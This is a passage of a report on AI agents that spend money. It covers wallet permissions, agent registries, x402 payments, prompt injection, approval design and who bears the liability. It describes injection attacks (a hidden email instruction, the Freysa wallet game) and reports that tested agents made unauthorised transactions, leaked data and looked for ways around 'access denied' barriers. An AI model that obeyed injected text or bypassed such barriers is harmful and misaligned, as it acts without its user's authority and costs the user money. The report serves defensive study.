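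None of the checks tests whether a trade makes sense. The agent might spend its $100 on a token that was created that morning and is worthless by evening. The wallet could stop some bad trades by restricting the agent to a list of well-known tokens, or by rejecting prices far from a published reference. But if the agent acts on a false rumour and buys a well-known token at the market price, the trade would still pass.

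The user can revoke the key early, but the revocation takes effect only once the network confirms it, so any trade confirmed before then will still go through. ERC-7710 therefore tells applications to simulate each action before submitting it, since a permission that worked earlier may no longer be valid.

ERC-7715 acknowledges that users have to trust their wallet software to enforce all this correctly. It also warns that a malicious application could pose as a legitimate one and trick users into approving a broad permission.

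### Losses by agents with wallets

In November 2024, the creators of an agent called Freysa gave it a wallet, instructed it never to send the money to anyone, and charged the public to try to get it to do so. After nearly 500 messages, a player won about $47,000 by getting the agent to treat its tool for sending money as one for receiving it. This was a game, and players' fees had funded most of the prize, but it showed that an instruction to a model provides little protection. If the account's code had rejected outgoing transfers, the agent could not have sent the money, whatever messages it received.

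In March 2025 an attacker got into the dashboard that maintainers used to control AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, and had the agent send 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. Better security for the dashboard would have prevented this, and a daily limit on the wallet would have reduced the loss.

Both agents could move large sums without anyone's approval, which a session key is meant to prevent. Two incidents are weak evidence of how often agents lose money, and losses from poor trades are harder to count because they look like ordinary trading.

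### Who holds the key

A session key limits the agent, but somebody still has to keep the main key.

| Arrangement | Who can spend | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps the only key | The user, who approves every transaction | Losing the key; approving without reading |
| The user keeps the main key and the agent has a session key | The user without limits, the agent within them | Bad trades within the limits; faults in the wallet's code |
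| The agent provider keeps the key | The provider, for the user | Theft from the provider; a frozen account; the provider closing |
| The user and a provider each keep part of the key | Both together | Neither can sign if the other part is unavailable |
| Secure hardware keeps the key | The program sealed inside | Flaws in the chip; bad decisions by that program |

If the provider keeps the key, the user can recover access after losing a phone, and the agent can work overnight. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms that hold the wallets of all their users' agents and top them up from a single treasury. But this brings back a company that can refuse a transaction, and its treasury is an obvious target for thieves.

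Splitting the key means that a thief can't steal all of it from one place. Dynamic, which sells wallet software, describes using a split key to sign a limited permission for an agent. It also offers unrestricted permissions, which it recommends only in trusted settings, such as agent wallets that the user controls. An agent with an unrestricted permission can empty the account, however carefully the user and the provider guard their parts of the key.

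Secure hardware runs a program in a sealed part of a processor, where even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read the signing key. It can also prove which program is running. But if the agent runs inside and a web page deceives it, the hardware will still sign a bad transaction, so it is more useful for protecting a key than for controlling how it is used. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, recommends giving agents limited, temporary signing access instead of a raw private key.

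A session key is probably the best of these arrangements for someone who can look after a main key, because the agent can work alone and the user can still withdraw its access. Many people can't reliably look after a key for years, and they may be safer with a provider.

### Decentralised identifiers

An agent's blockchain address doesn't reveal whom the agent works for. A decentralised identifier (DID) can help link the address to that user. The holder controls the DID with a cryptographic key, usually without getting it from a company, and the World Wide Web Consortium maintains the DID standard. The DID leads to a document, often stored on a blockchain, that lists the holder's public keys and contact addresses. A service can look up the key and check the agent's signature without asking the agent provider.

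Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose using decentralised identifiers (DIDs) for delegation. In their example, Alice and her agent each have a DID, and Alice signs a verifiable credential that names the agent's DID and lets it trade up to $50,000 during a stated period. Before carrying out a trade, a smart-contract wallet checks that Alice owns the agent, that she granted this permission, that the period hasn't ended, and that she hasn't revoked the grant. Ramil and colleagues prove that the wallet acts if and only if all four conditions are true, assuming the blockchain works. The conditions don't include a running total of the amount traded. Without one, the $50,000 would limit each trade separately, and the agent could make any number of trades.

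The same design tries to detect a change of model. The owner registers a hash of the model's weights, but outsiders can't inspect the weights of a running agent, so services compare the agent's behaviour with what the owner declared. For example, an agent that should answer within 200 milliseconds would trigger a warning if it took 220. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that a substitute model goes undetected if it stays within tolerance on every measure.

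They also prove that an attacker can't impersonate a registered agent without its key. However, one person can still register thousands of new agents, each with a valid DID. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and it is the main weakness of open registries.

### Registries for agents that have never met

ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard also called "Trustless Agents", is meant to help agents find each other and judge whom to trust. According to Singh, people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It has three registries:

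- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, which links to a file listing what the agent does and how to reach it, for instance through A2A or MCP.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback. Anyone may rate an agent except its owner and the accounts authorised to manage it.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of particular jobs. A validator might repeat the work and lose a deposit if its verdict is dishonest, or secure hardware might prove which program ran.

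The first two registries have been live on Ethereum since January 2026 and now run on more than twenty networks. The Validation Registry is meant for the most valuable jobs, but Singh reported in September that it was not part of the official deployment, because its developers had withdrawn it for rework.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and feedback record on three chains up to 13 May 2026. They flagged reviewers as probably coordinated if the money in their accounts traced back to the same source.

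| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once theirs is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Ling and colleagues point out that a legitimate platform also funds many wallets from one source, so shared funding doesn't prove that one party controls the wallets, and some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine. Even so, at least 98.7% of the feedback on each chain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid the agent or given it a task.

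Faking a reputation is cheap because the registry's summary function takes a plain average. If an agent has ten ratings that average 80, ten more ratings of 100 raise the average to 90, at a cost of about 2.7 cents on Base. The registry also doesn't limit ratings to 100. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

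An earlier version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* limited scores to between 0 and 100 and let clients rate an agent only after the agent had authorised them. It warned that Sybil attacks would still be possible. The standard leaves it to other services to filter the raw feedback, and Singh advises counting only reviews from known clients or those with proof of payment. At most 0.6% of the feedback on any of the three chains includes such proof, so requiring it would leave little feedback to count. A seller can also obtain proof by paying itself from a second wallet, or buy an agent with a good record, because the identity tokens are transferable and the reputation goes with them.

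*AgentValve* (2026) limits how much money can depend on a reputation. An agent that pays whenever a score is high enough could lose any amount to a faked score, so *AgentValve* limits payments by the trust that honest participants have extended to others. An attacker can create a thousand identities that vouch for each other, but this doesn't increase the trust that honest participants have extended to any of them. The drawback is that an honest newcomer whom nobody trusts yet can't receive much either.

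Public feedback also reduces clients' privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* notes that anyone can list all the feedback a client has given an agent, which could reveal patterns in how the client trades.

Few registered agents seem to have customers. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95% of the agents registered on Ethereum by 9 June 2026 had no recorded clients, and that agents rarely rated each other. Some of these agents may do business that isn't recorded on the blockchain, and Ethereum's higher fees probably push activity to other chains.

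### Paying for a web page with x402

x402 lets an agent pay for something on the web without opening an account. It uses HTTP 402, a "Payment Required" code that web designers reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. Coinbase introduced the protocol in May 2025, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

Suppose the traveller's agent wants flight data that costs two cents. It requests the page, and the service responds with code 402, a price and a payment address. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount of USDC. A company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee, and the service sends the data. Card fees on a payment this small could exceed the price of the data. But the agent has no automatic right to a refund if the data is wrong. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security analysis of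 x402, cites a refund protocol and an escrow service that others have built for such cases.

FintecDaily quotes figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis, which counted more than 165 million x402 payments, worth over $50 million in total, by September 2026. About 87% were for ten cents or less. The largest category was the use of AI models.

Much of this volume is artificial. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase operates, from September 2025 to June 2026. To identify artificial payments, they traced whether the money ever reached somebody outside the group of linked wallets that sent it. They couldn't rely on machine-like behaviour as a sign, because genuine agents also pay small, identical amounts at regular intervals.

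| What happened to the money | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| It went back to the same wallet or never left a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| It moved between linked wallets | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| It reached a wallet with no known link to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November 2025. In another group, a funder funded 337 wallets that made 31.6 million payments to one address. That address returned 98% of the money to the funder. Because facilitators pay the network fees, such payments cost the sender almost nothing. The fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000.

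The genuine market on Base was therefore worth at most $20.3 million over those 280 days. That figure includes all payments between linked wallets, some of which may come from real customers of a platform that holds its users' wallets. Stripe recorded about as much in agent orders over one long weekend. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 from apparently independent payers to services listed in x402's main catalogue. Private services don't have to be listed there, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two. About half of the web hosts in the catalogue no longer requested payment when the researchers tested them.

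### Where the trust goes

Decentralisation removes the need to ask a service for permission, at least when the service is a smart contract. It also means users don't have to rely on the agent provider to respect a spending limit, because the account enforces the limit and anyone who can read the code can check it. OAuth and AP2 leave that enforcement to companies.

Most of the other trust moves to less visible parties. Users rely on whoever wrote the wallet and the exchange's contract, and a mistake in either can lose them money that nobody can recover. One facilitator handled 64% of the x402 payments on Base that Ling and colleagues examined. It can refuse to submit a payment but can't redirect one, because the agent's signature fixes the amount and the recipient. *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that 98.8% of agents' crypto payments use USDC, so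 Circle, its issuer, could stop almost any of these agents from paying. With ERC-8004, the services that filter its feedback decide who looks trustworthy, rather than a marketplace.

If the airline and the hotel both accepted a euro stablecoin, the traveller could pay both from one smart account that enforced the €200 cap on the total, which most of the other systems don't do. ERC-7710 also requires a batch of actions to succeed or fail as a whole. If the agent submitted the €140 and €75 payments together, the account would reject both because they total €215, so the traveller wouldn't end up paying for a new flight without being able to afford the hotel change. But few airlines or hotels take payment this way, and their bookings are in private databases, so a smart contract can't make the hotel move the reservation even if it pays on time.

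## How a permitted agent can still do the wrong thing

A valid token, like a signed mandate, doesn't show that the user wanted what the agent did. The airline could receive a permitted request to move the traveller to the 06:10 flight for €140, even though the traveller never wanted to leave that early. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that even a correct result doesn't prove that the agent stayed within its authority. An agent that books the right flight may have sent the traveller's documents to an outside service while booking it.

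Several faults could lead to the same request. The traveller may have asked for "the earliest flight" and meant the earliest one after breakfast. The agent may have understood the request but misread 18:10 as 06:10. Or a page the agent opened may have contained text telling it to pick that flight, and the agent mistook this for an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The airline can't tell these faults apart, but they need different remedies. Asking the traveller would clear up the misunderstanding, and checking the final details would catch the misreading. For prompt injection, the agent also needs safeguards against following instructions in what it reads.

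### Misunderstandings and mistakes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the company's agents caused harm nobody asked for while working with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. OpenAI made the tasks difficult with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complex permissions, but every task could be completed safely. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions telling the model when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase.

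| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

For transactions, adding the policy to the older model helped about as much as switching to the newer one. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, perhaps because an agent that doesn't realise it is disclosing something has no reason to ask. The failure rates are probably much higher than in everyday use, since OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke failures. They also don't separate misunderstandings from slips.

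Some agents also try too hard to finish a task. In another of OpenAI's tests, the agent ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%, mostly where little was at stake. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly said that agents had done more than they were asked while staying inside their permitted workspace. If a hotel refused to move the traveller's reservation, an agent like this might cancel it and book another room, and a token for "change bookings" could well permit both steps.

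### Prompt injection

The model inside an agent receives the user's request and the text of web pages as one stream of words. Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data, but a language model has to infer from context which words are instructions, and it can be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. If the attack works, an agent asked to summarise the inbox forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing anything about them. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed to this kind of attack.

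An agent has to follow some of the instructions on a page to do its job. For example, a hotel's website may require guests to enter a booking reference before changing a room. *Rethinking Access Control* therefore distinguishes information from authority. The agent can learn from the hotel's page that the fee is €75, but it can't treat the page as proof that the traveller agreed to pay it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes keeping two records to enforce this distinction. One tracks who passed authority to whom, and the other tracks where each piece of information came from and where it may go. The software checks both before each action. The airline appears in both records because it carries out the agent's requests and also supplies text that the agent reads. Without the second record, text from a stranger can lead the agent to use the user's authority for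 the stranger's purposes, as in the confused deputy problem.

### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic tested its browser agents in 110 environments, each containing an attack that the agent was certain to encounter, with ten attempts in each. A program checked whether each attempt had worked. Without extra safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1. None succeeded in "auto mode", which scans incoming text for injected instructions and separately checks the agent's actions before they happen. The Decoder reported that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and contrasted this with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

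Zero successful attacks in 1,100 attempts does not rule out occasional successes. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.27%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the ten attempts in each environment are so similar that they count as one, it could be as high as about 2.7%. Anthropic also reused attacks it had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the current model and its safeguards.

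*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows that attackers can get past a detector by revising their attacks. Its detector, which checks each page before the agent reads it, blocked 94.53% of the original hostile pages. But an automated attacker that could revise each attack up to 64 times eventually succeeded in 84.18% of tasks, compared with 93.55% without the detector. The detector mainly slowed the attacker down, raising the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17. The agent ran on a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the result is better evidence about the detector than about the best agents. Users may not notice such an attack, since an agent can complete both their task and the attacker's.

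| Test | Agent | Attacks | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, browser | Claude Fable 5.1 | Fixed, 10 attempts in each of 110 environments | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |
| Anthropic, whole computer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Trained on the test, 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
| Anthropic, coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | Trained on the test, 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
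| *BrowseSafe++* | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Adaptive, up to 64 attempts in each of 1,024 tasks | 93.55% of tasks | 84.18% |

Fable 5.1 did much worse in the coding test than in Anthropic's other two tests, largely because the attacker was stronger. It had trained for longer and on more varied attacks than an earlier version, which had succeeded in only 9.26% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers the test unrealistically favourable to the attacker, since real attackers seldom get to practise on their exact target or make 200 attempts unnoticed.

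Without those safeguards, all of the new attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A safety filter sends requests that may involve hacking to Opus 4.8, which is easier to manipulate. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks also came in sessions that had switched to an older model. A user who chooses an agent for its resistance to prompt injection may therefore get a less resistant model for part of the task.

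The security company Gray Swan provides a comparison between developers, using about 1,800 attacks collected from public competitions. Over 15 attempts, the estimated success rate was 1.0% against Claude Fable 5.1 and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because the two companies reported on slightly different sets of attacks. OpenAI's own test shows a larger improvement, with the share of attacks that succeeded falling about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in that test, so Gray Swan's threefold drop is probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

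### From one page to a hundred

A low success rate can add up. If each hostile page has a 1% chance of hijacking an agent, and the pages are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If each hostile page had a 0.1% chance of hijacking the agent, the chance of at least one hijack across 100 such pages would be about 10%. If one page in 1,000 were hostile, the agent would have to open about 100,000 pages to encounter 100 hostile ones, and few people booking travel will need it to open that many. But the agent provider has to consider all its users. If a million people's agents each open one hostile page and 1% of the attacks succeed, about 10,000 agents will be hijacked.

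Assuming that attack attempts are independent overstates the risk to one user from repeated attempts. In Anthropic's browser environments, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten tries would have succeeded in about 23% of the environments, but this happened in only 9%. VentureBeat reports the same pattern for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. A single attempt to hijack it while it operated a computer worked 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts worked 78.6% of the time, although with independent attempts a success would have been almost certain. Attacks seem to fail every time in some situations and succeed repeatedly in others. An attacker who finds a situation where an attack works can reuse it against everyone with the same agent.

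### What protection costs in completed tasks

Telling the model to be careful is the easiest defence, but it may not help much. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested warnings in the instructions given to an agent built on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent tried to follow hostile pop-ups in 97–98% of runs with the warnings and 98.8% without them. It completed the attacker's whole task in only 35–38% of runs, but the warnings didn't reduce that figure either.

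A stronger approach separates the user's instructions from the content of pages. CaMeL, a system from Google researchers, plans the task from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted. A second model, which can't take actions, extracts facts from the pages. The hotel's page can then supply the fee but can't add a new step to the plan.

CaMeL also limits what the agent may combine. Reading the traveller's email, opening a stranger's website and sending a message may each be harmless, but together they let a stranger obtain the email. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can refuse to send private information to an address taken from a web page. But legitimate tasks often need the same combination. To move the hotel reservation, the agent may have to find the booking in the traveller's inbox, look up the hotel's address on its website and send a message there.

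Other defences, such as MELON, examine the agent's proposed actions. MELON reruns a step without the user's request. If the agent still proposes the same action, the instruction probably came from the page, so MELON blocks the action. PromptArmor instead uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions before they reach the agent, while a classifier such as DeBERTa only flags suspicious text.

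*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared these defences, measuring both how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed the user's task while under attack. With a Llama model, the results on newly generated attacks were:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 35% |
| MELON | 20% | 35% |
| DeBERTa | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| PromptArmor | 5% | 35% |
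| CaMeL | 2.5% | 25% |

With GPT-4o mini, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 45% to 5%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 70% to 32.5%. With PromptArmor, 12.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 75% of tasks. PromptArmor looks better overall on these figures, but it relies on a model to recognise attacks, and an attacker can refine an attack until the model misses it. CaMeL's restrictions don't depend on such recognition. The models in these tests are old and weak, and a better agent might find more ways to finish a task within CaMeL's limits.

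Software can also check each action against a policy for the task, such as one that permits changes only to booking K7QX2M. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such system, Progent, which reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Attacks written to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, though the paper cautions that those attacks may have been weak and that it tested only one weak model. A policy also stops some of the agent's own mistakes, such as changing the wrong booking, but a narrow one will block useful steps that nobody foresaw, such as trying a guesthouse when the hotel is full.

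Anthropic's 0% with auto mode measures only how often attacks succeeded. An agent that refused to do anything would also score 0%, so users need the number of completed tasks as well to judge how much less useful the protection makes the agent.

### Which actions need approval

Asking the user takes their time and attention, but it doesn't make the task fail unless nobody answers. OpenAI's policy requires approval for purchases and some messages, and Meta's Muse asks before similar actions. A sensible rule would require approval for any action that spends money, sends private information to someone new, or is hard to reverse, as most blockchain payments are. The agent should also ask when an instruction has two plausible meanings and the choice between them matters.

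*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that checking each action separately isn't always enough, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. In the rebooking case, the agent could find out both prices before committing to either, then ask the traveller once about the €215 total, while keeping the original flight is still an option.

### Approval without reading

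People often approve requests they haven't read. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research from 2012 in which few users paid attention to or understood the permissions that apps requested on installation. It also cites a 2010 study in which people accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate. Agents add to the problem because they can ask for approval so often.

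*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both. Because the reports cover only cases of damage, they can't show how often careless approval leads to harm. They do suggest that it would be unfair to blame inattentive users when the requests give them so little information.

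Asking a user for approval more often can make an agent less safe, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026). Suppose one system asks five times a day and flags 70% of harmful actions, and its rested user rejects 90% of those. Together they stop 63% of harmful actions. Another system asks 300 times a day and flags every harmful action, but its tired user rejects only 20% of them. These numbers are invented, and the point at which extra requests start to do harm will depend on the person and the task.

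### Ways to ask less often

The OpenID Foundation white paper by South and colleagues describes three alternatives to approving each action. The user can set limits in advance, such as a budget, and let software enforce them. The user can instead approve a goal, such as travel to a conference, which software translates into narrow permissions. Or the system can allow routine actions and request approval on the user's phone only when something looks unusual. Preset limits are the easiest to enforce. Approving a goal is more convenient, but the translation can go wrong in the same way as the original instruction. Asking only about unusual actions depends on the system recognising them, and a hijacked agent may make a purchase that looks normal.

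Users can set rules in advance without technical knowledge. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people without a software background set rules in plain language for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. Each rule allows the agent to act, requires it to ask first, or forbids the action. A traveller could allow spending up to €50, require the agent to ask above that, and forbid deletion. These rules match people's worries better than a list of API scopes does, but the right answer may change with the situation. If the traveller were stranded at midnight, they might gladly let the agent spend more than €50 without asking.

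Products on the market offer less choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. Often the only alternative to constant permission requests was a language model that reviewed actions automatically and gave the user little or no control. Automatic review isn't subject to fatigue, and Anthropic's browser results suggest that it can work well as part of a larger system. But the model has to infer what the user would have wanted, so it may approve the 06:10 flight for the same reason the agent chose it.

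A system could learn from the user's past decisions and stop asking about actions they always approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the work, rather than growing trust. The system would then treat the user's inattention as permission and ask even less. It could reduce that risk by learning only from decisions the user had time to consider, and by continuing to ask about payments no matter how often the user has approved them.

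## Who answers for an agent's mistakes

Some mistakes will get past any approval rule. Suppose the traveller tells the agent to spend at most €200 on a hotel, and it books a non-refundable room for €900. Under current law, the traveller probably owes the hotel the full price and has a weak claim against the bank. The claim against the agent provider looks stronger in principle, but the provider's terms may limit it. Most of this is untested, because courts seem to have decided hardly any disputes over overspending by consumers' agents.

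### The contract with the hotel

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. Under section 14, which appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew about or reviewed what they did. The traveller's agent and the hotel's booking system could therefore agree on the €900 room without the traveller or anyone at the hotel knowing. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

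Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, and section 9 of the act determines whom it binds. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record resulted from an act of that person or their software. The drafters thought of such software as a tool, and people generally answer for the results of the tools they use. Their example was a computer that reorders stock within set parameters. The example doesn't quite fit the €900 booking, which fell outside the traveller's parameters, though the hotel may have had no way to know that. The drafters also foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition.

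The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Other law determines whether the action is attributable to that person.

UETA offers two ways out of an erroneous contract. First, someone who makes a slip while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as typing 11 nights instead of 1, can sometimes cancel if the system gave no chance to correct it. This doesn't help the traveller, whose own agent made the mistake. The second rule is more promising for the traveller. If both parties agreed to use a procedure that detects errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. A hotel that agreed to check signed spending limits and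 then skipped the check might therefore lose the €900 booking. An ordinary web booking includes no such agreement, so the general law of mistake applies, and the traveller would usually have to show that the hotel caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the newer Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, and wrote it with AI in mind. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Article 7 first applies any method of attribution the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes an action to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The official guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The provider controls how the agent works, but the traveller started the errand and gets the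 room, so the traveller probably has the stronger link to the booking.

Attribution under the Model Law doesn't decide who finally pays. An optional provision, Article 8, would stop the hotel from relying on the booking if two conditions are true:

- the traveller could not reasonably have expected the agent to make it, and
- the hotel knew, or should have known, that the traveller did not expect it.

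The traveller might find the first condition harder to meet as more people learn that agents make such mistakes. The second depends on what the hotel could see. If it saw only a name and a card number, it would have no reason for suspicion, but it would if it also saw a signed €200 limit. Article 8 also covers interference by outsiders, so it could apply after a prompt injection. A hotel that had hidden the injected instruction in its own page would certainly know that the booking was unexpected.

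A Singapore case shows how hard it is to prove what someone knew when programs make the deal. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let a program run by the trading firm B2C2 sell at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. No human knew about the trades as they happened, so the court examined what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program. It did not find that the programmer had set out to exploit a mistake. UNCITRAL considered a general rule for inferring a person's state of mind from a system's design and use, but left the matter to judges.

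### Why agency law fits poorly

If a human travel agent had made the same booking, agency law would determine who was liable. The traveller would have to honour the booking if they had given the hotel reason to believe the travel agent had authority to spend €900. The travel agent would then owe the traveller compensation for ignoring the limit. If the traveller had given no such reason, the travel agent would generally be liable to the hotel for claiming authority they lacked.

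Software can't agree to act for someone, owe them a duty or pay compensation, so it can't bear a loss as an agent usually can under agency law. The loss therefore stays with the traveller or the hotel unless another rule moves it to the provider.

The provider, though, is a company, and a company can be a legal agent. UNCITRAL's guide leaves agency law in place and notes that a person may use an automated system on someone else's behalf. If a court found that the provider had undertaken to book hotels for the traveller, the provider would have to follow the traveller's instructions as a travel agent would. Providers will prefer to describe the AI agent as a tool that the user operates. The Ninth Circuit used similar language in Amazon's case against Perplexity, but only about hacking law, and *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ruling left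 room for contract and tort claims.

Companies have had little success in blaming the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$812 because the chatbot had given wrong information about bereavement fares. A California statute in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Article 10 of the Model Law similarly prevents a party from escaping its legal duties just because it used an automated system. None of these rules divides the loss between the traveller, who used the agent, and the company that developed it.

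### When the bank has to refund

If the traveller used a US debit card, the bank's duty to refund depends on Regulation E. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave a means of access, such as a card or PIN, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

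The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explains the exclusion in its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*. If a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority they were given with the card, the consumer is fully liable. Giving credentials to an agent can weaken a consumer's claim in the same way. Under the interpretation in a legal analysis on Mondaq, the regulation presumes such a payment is authorised even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. Removing the agent in its own settings may not count as notifying the bank, and notifying the bank protects the consumer only against later transfers.

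The payment-dispute company Chargeflow (2026) points out that Regulation E does not specify whether an AI agent counts as a person with authority to transfer funds. This may not matter for the €900 booking, because the payment is hard to call unauthorised either way. If the agent or its provider counts as a person, the traveller gave that person the card, and if the agent is only a tool, the traveller used it to make the payment.

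The distinction matters more after a prompt injection. The CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who initiated it obtained the card or code from the consumer through fraud. A thief who tricks the agent into revealing a card number and then uses it arguably fits that description. But if the thief instead gets the agent to buy a worthless voucher, the thief never holds the card, and the bank can argue that the traveller's own agent made the payment.

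Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, apparent authority is enough to make a payment authorised. An agent that seems entitled to use the card could therefore bind the cardholder. The Mondaq analysis notes that cardholders can also dispute goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This gives them more grounds for a dispute than debit card users have, but it helps little here because the hotel is offering exactly the room the agent booked.

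In the European Union, PSD2 still applies, and a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. A traveller who hurriedly approved €900 on their phone has consented, whatever they had told the agent. If the agent paid without asking, the traveller can argue that they never consented to the amount. The bank may answer that sharing a login was grossly negligent, which can leave the payer with the whole loss. PSD2 also gives payers eight weeks to reclaim a payment taken through a merchant if they authorised no exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. That might cover a €200 instruction that led to a €900 charge, unless the agent's click on the €900 total counts as authorising the exact amount.

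Replacement rules are close to becoming law. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on them by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still had to vote, according to Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* describes a rule that treats a payment as unauthorised if a fraudster initiates or changes it, and requires the payment company to refund all of it. If the rule covers prompt injection, the bank would pay when an attacker steered the agent to the €900 room. The traveller might still pay when the agent misread the price, even though the two bookings could look identical on the bank statement.

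Banks would also have to offer spending limits. A €200 limit would block the €900 payment, which is more useful than arguing over a refund afterwards.

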